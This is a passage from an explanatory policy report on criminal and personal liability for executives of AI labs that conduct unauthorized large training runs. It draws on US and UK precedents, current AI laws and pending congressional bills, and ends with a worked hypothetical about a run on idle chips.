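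Criminal investigators can also use search warrants and plea agreements, which help them get evidence from insiders such as Sun. Longer sentences may add less. In a 2013 review of research on deterrence, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters people more than the severity of punishment. Money spent on detection might therefore deter more unauthorized training runs than raising a maximum sentence from 10 years to 20.

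Opponents object that the rules are too vague to justify prison sentences. People can disagree about what counts toward even a numerical threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP. Suppose a lab counts 9.8 × 10^25 operations for its final model, and the regulator adds 5 × 10^24 for an abandoned experiment whose results the lab reused. The regulator's total is 1.03 × 10^26, so the project is a crime only by the regulator's count. A ban on "superintelligence" would be much harder to apply, and US courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids.

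California's legislators faced this objection with SB 1047. Earlier versions required developers to submit safety certifications under penalty of perjury, but legislators removed that provision in August 2024 after industry criticism.

Fear of prosecution could also discourage lawful research. If training above 10^24 FLOP were a crime, a university might cancel a run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP because its lawyers worried about a counting error. The risk is greatest with low thresholds because they affect researchers who have no compliance department.

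Most of these problems are manageable if the law separates mistakes from deliberate concealment. A late report or a counting error would lead to a civil fine, and only people who knowingly lied to the regulator or hid a training run would risk prison. Export law already works roughly this way. Prosecutors could charge an operator who removed a cluster from the registry, but not the lab with the disputed count if it had disclosed its method.

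Relocation is harder to prevent. A developer facing prison in one country could rent chips in another, and countries usually extradite people only for conduct that is a crime in both. If the United States alone banned unauthorized training, a developer abroad might be safe as long as it stayed there. Even if both countries banned it, an arrest wouldn't be guaranteed. Taiwan prosecutes chip smugglers itself, but it has no extradition treaty with the United States, and Chang, who lives there according to US prosecutors, has yet to appear in the New York court.

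## Personal liability for executives

When a company pays a fine, its investors bear most of the cost, and the executive who approved the violation may lose nothing. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) argues that AI executives should personally face legal consequences if they knowingly endanger the public.

A law can hold an executive liable for taking part in an offense, for failing to prevent it while in charge, for signing a false certificate about it, or for breaching a regulator's order. Ordinary criminal law already covers executives who take part, which is why prosecutors could charge Super Micro's co-founder without charging the company. The other grounds can apply to executives who had no part in the training run, and they differ mainly in how much the executive must have known.

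### Convicted over rats in a warehouse

Under the American responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors can convict a manager who had the power to prevent a violation and didn't, even if the manager knew nothing about it. The doctrine comes from food and drug law. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), a jury convicted a company's president of shipping mislabeled and adulterated drugs, though it couldn't agree on whether the company itself was guilty. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction five to four, reasoning that the law could place the risk on someone otherwise innocent but "standing in responsible relation to a public danger".

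John Park was president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees, when inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. He testified that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates". But the government had warned him a year earlier about similar conditions in Philadelphia, where mostly the same people oversaw sanitation. A court convicted Park on five counts and fined him $50 for each. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction and ruled that managers must prevent violations as well as correct them.

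The law doesn't require officers to do what is "objectively impossible". An officer can claim to have been powerless to prevent the violation but must offer some evidence. The government then has to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the officer had the power to prevent it.

Courts have allowed short prison terms under the doctrine. In the leading recent case, *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit upheld three-month sentences for the owner of an Iowa egg company and his son. Officials estimated that salmonella in the company's eggs had made about 56,000 people ill. Prosecutors accepted that neither man knew the eggs were contaminated, but the trial judge found that both knew or should have known of the risk. One appeals judge concluded that the doctrine requires negligence, and another would have thrown out the prison terms because the men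 lacked a guilty mind. The US Chamber of Commerce argued in a brief, described on its *United States v. DeCoster* page, that the Constitution bars prison for an offense that requires no fault.

The Eighth Circuit relied partly on the penalty being "relatively small", since the offense is a misdemeanor with a maximum sentence of one year. A training law could probably impose similarly short sentences without requiring proof of knowledge, but prosecutors would almost certainly have to prove knowledge to obtain the 20 years in the Sanders-Casar bill.

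The doctrine has produced few prosecutions, and the food-safety lawyer Marler calls *Park* "seldom used" in *why would you ever risk being a Food Company CEO?*. One prominent later case gives little reason to think the doctrine deters misconduct. In 2007 three executives of Purdue, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, pleaded guilty as responsible officers and agreed to pay $34.5 million. In 2020 the company pleaded guilty to federal felonies for conduct that began the year its executives were convicted.

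### What a signature adds

After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that each periodic financial report meets legal requirements and fairly presents the company's finances. Under Title 18 of the U.S. Code, an executive who knowingly signs a false certification faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the executive does so willfully, the limits are 20 years and $5 million.

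A signature on a report shows who vouched for it, but not whether they knew it was false. In 2003 prosecutors brought the first case against a chief executive for certifying false financial reports, charging Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud, but a jury acquitted Scrushy on all counts in 2005.

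The act may still have changed how companies report their profits. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that after 2002 companies manipulated accounting estimates less but more often changed their operations to reach profit targets, for example by cutting research spending. The act also tightened auditing, so nobody can attribute the change to certification alone. A compute certificate might have a similar effect. A lab that stopped misreporting its totals could instead plan more runs just below the threshold.

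### Britain's named managers

Britain's Senior Managers Regime took effect for banks in 2016 and later spread to most financial firms. A regulator must approve each senior manager. The firm must also file a statement of what each one is responsible for, which spares investigators the usual argument about who was in charge. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban that manager, but only if it shows that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

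Regulators have used these powers sparingly. In 2018 they fined Barclays' chief executive, Jes Staley, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over a computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts. A related crime, causing a bank to fail through a reckless decision, carries up to seven years in prison, but no one appears to have been prosecuted for it.

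In a 2020 review by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, about 95 percent of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behavior. Firms have a reason to tell their regulator that, so the figure is weak evidence of better conduct, though it does suggest that managers noticed the rules.

The Online Safety Act 2023 applies a narrower version to internet companies. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can demand information and require the company to name a senior manager responsible for the answer. If the company fails to comply and the manager didn't take all reasonable steps to prevent that, the manager faces up to two years in prison. Senior officers who consented to a company's breach of certain Ofcom decisions on child safety, or caused it by neglect, can also face prosecution. Ofcom does not appear to have prosecuted a manager under either provision.

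An AI regulator could use the same approach to get computing records from a lab that keeps stalling. It wouldn't have to prove an illegal training run first, because withholding the records would be the offense.

### What AI executives risk in December 2026

No AI law in force in California, New York or the EU appears to give a named executive a duty that carries personal penalties. California's SB 53 penalizes large developers, but it also requires them to share reports from their anonymous internal channels with officers and directors every quarter, which could later help prove what an executive knew. New York's RAISE Act requires a company to name contacts, but being a contact doesn't make someone liable for the company's violations. In the EU, the AI Act's fines for general-purpose models fall on the provider. A voluntary code asks developers of the largest models to assign responsibility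 for risk within the company, but it sets no personal penalties.

Executives therefore face mostly older laws. The FTC can bring a case against an executive who took part in a deceptive practice or had the authority to control it. Its 2023 order against the alcohol-delivery company Drizly also bound the chief executive, James Cory Rellas. If he moves to a senior post at another company that handles many people's data, he must make sure it has a security program. A similar order could continue to bind an AI executive who moves to another lab, but the FTC would first need a deceptive or unfair practice to act against.

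According to the U.S. Code, an executive who defrauds investors in a public company can face up to 25 years in prison, and other fraud laws cover private companies. In April 2025 prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with telling investors that AI completed purchases when contractors did much of the work. These laws would apply to a secret training run only if the executive deceived investors about something that mattered to them. The Sarbanes-Oxley certificate is even less likely to apply, because it covers financial reports and a lab without public reporting duties doesn't sign one. Under export law, an executive can go to prison for willfully diverting chips, but not for training on chips obtained lawfully.

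Baker (2026) argues in *Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable* that existing criminal law is enough to deal with harm from AI if prosecutors use it. He doubts that the current Justice Department would, though he adds that the law doesn't end with that department. His argument works better for an AI system that injures someone than for a training run that has hurt nobody.

Congress has several proposals that go further.

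| Bill | Whom it would punish | Personal penalty |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Anyone who willfully breaks an emergency order or directs others to | Up to 10 years and $1 million per violation |
| Sanders-Casar | Anyone who violates or tries to evade the pause or ban | Up to 20 years |
| Hawley-Murphy | Developers and operators of AI agents involved in hacking | Criminal and civil liability |
| GUARD Act | Companies whose chatbots sexually exploit minors or urge them to harm themselves | Described as falling on companies |

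None of these bills appears to have become law. By September 17, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the Hawley-Murphy bill. The GUARD Act passed the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Sen. Hawley, 2026). Sanders and Casar compare the prison term they propose to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

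The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines personal liability most precisely. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it, and would also bind anyone who knew of it and helped the developer continue. A provisional order could last 45 days, longer than the 29-day run in the first test case. But the order must identify the model, so officials would have to discover the run first. Developing a model without registering wouldn't by itself justify an order, and would cost a large developer only $10,000 a day, or $290,000 for 29 days.

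The bill doesn't appear to require executives to certify anything. An early draft of California's SB 1047 would have required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign an annual certificate of compliance. Legislators later dropped the perjury penalty for false certificates, but the version the governor vetoed still required a signed annual statement.

### A run on idle chips

Suppose a law requires a permit for any training run above 10^25 FLOP, and the chief executive must certify each quarter that no run exceeded the limit without one. On June 1 a research team starts an unapproved run on 20,000 idle H100s. At 40 percent utilization, the run crosses the limit on June 15. The chief executive signs the certificate on June 30, when the run has used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

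| Ground | Research lead | Chief executive | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Liable if the lead knew the run was unauthorized | Not liable without having ordered or approved it | Job logs, login records, messages |
| Failing to prevent it (*Park*) | Liable if the lead had authority to stop it | Liable unless powerless to prevent it; prison probably requires negligence | Organization chart, earlier warnings, monitoring budget |
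| Not taking reasonable steps (UK finance) | Probably not a senior manager | Liable if responsible for computing and controls were poor | Statement of responsibilities, meeting minutes |
| False certificate (Sarbanes-Oxley) | Liable if the lead deliberately caused the false statement | Liable only if the executive knew it was false | Drafts, briefing notes, staff's own certificates |
| Breach of an order | Liable for continuing after learning of the order | Liable for willfully letting it continue | Proof of delivery, timed job and power records |

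An honest chief executive would probably escape the certification charge. But in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court treated people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Prosecutors would have a much better case if the chief executive had seen a warning about the idle chips and canceled the usage report before signing.

The chips would leave good evidence. By June 30 the run would have used 14.4 million chip-hours, worth about $29 million at $2 each, on machines that the company listed as idle. Those machines would also have drawn about 20 megawatts, far more than idle chips should. It would be hard to believe that whoever managed the data center didn't know about the run, but easier to believe that a chief executive who saw only company-wide totals didn't.

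If the chief executive had signed the certificate on June 10, the statement that no run had exceeded the limit would have been true. The certificate should therefore also cover runs that are under way and expected to exceed the limit.

### Will the right person pay?

Critics worry that companies will choose a scapegoat. A lab could give a compliance officer formal responsibility for computing without the power to shut down a cluster. In the TSB case, regulators fined the chief information officer but do not appear to have fined the chief executive. A law can reduce this risk by specifying who must sign, as SB 1047 would have done, and by holding managers responsible for what they actually controlled. It can't prevent a powerful executive from giving orders orally.

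Personal liability also produces defensive paperwork. Before signing, a chief executive will ask vice presidents to sign certificates of their own, and they will ask the same of their staff. The company may end up with hundreds of signatures and no better control over its chips. Some of that paperwork is useful because it shows where a false figure came from. A regulator could get better results with less effort by requiring the chief executive's certificate to include automatic job logs and chip counts, and by limiting signatures to people who can stop a training run.

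Executives abroad are harder to reach. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its information requests, and the site's lawyers had already said it wouldn't pay. But executives can be arrested when they travel. French police arrested Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, at an airport near Paris in August 2024. A month later Telegram said it would give authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests. The timing suggests that personal risk changed the company's policy, though one case doesn't establish a general effect. A regulator could also require any company that needs a permit to have a responsible officer who lives in the country.

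Insurance weakens personal fines, since many companies buy policies that pay their executives' legal costs and settlements. These policies usually exclude deliberate crimes once a court has established guilt, and they can't protect an executive from prison. Lawmakers can also forbid companies to pay their executives' fines. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the main American law against bribing foreign officials, already does this for fines imposed under it.
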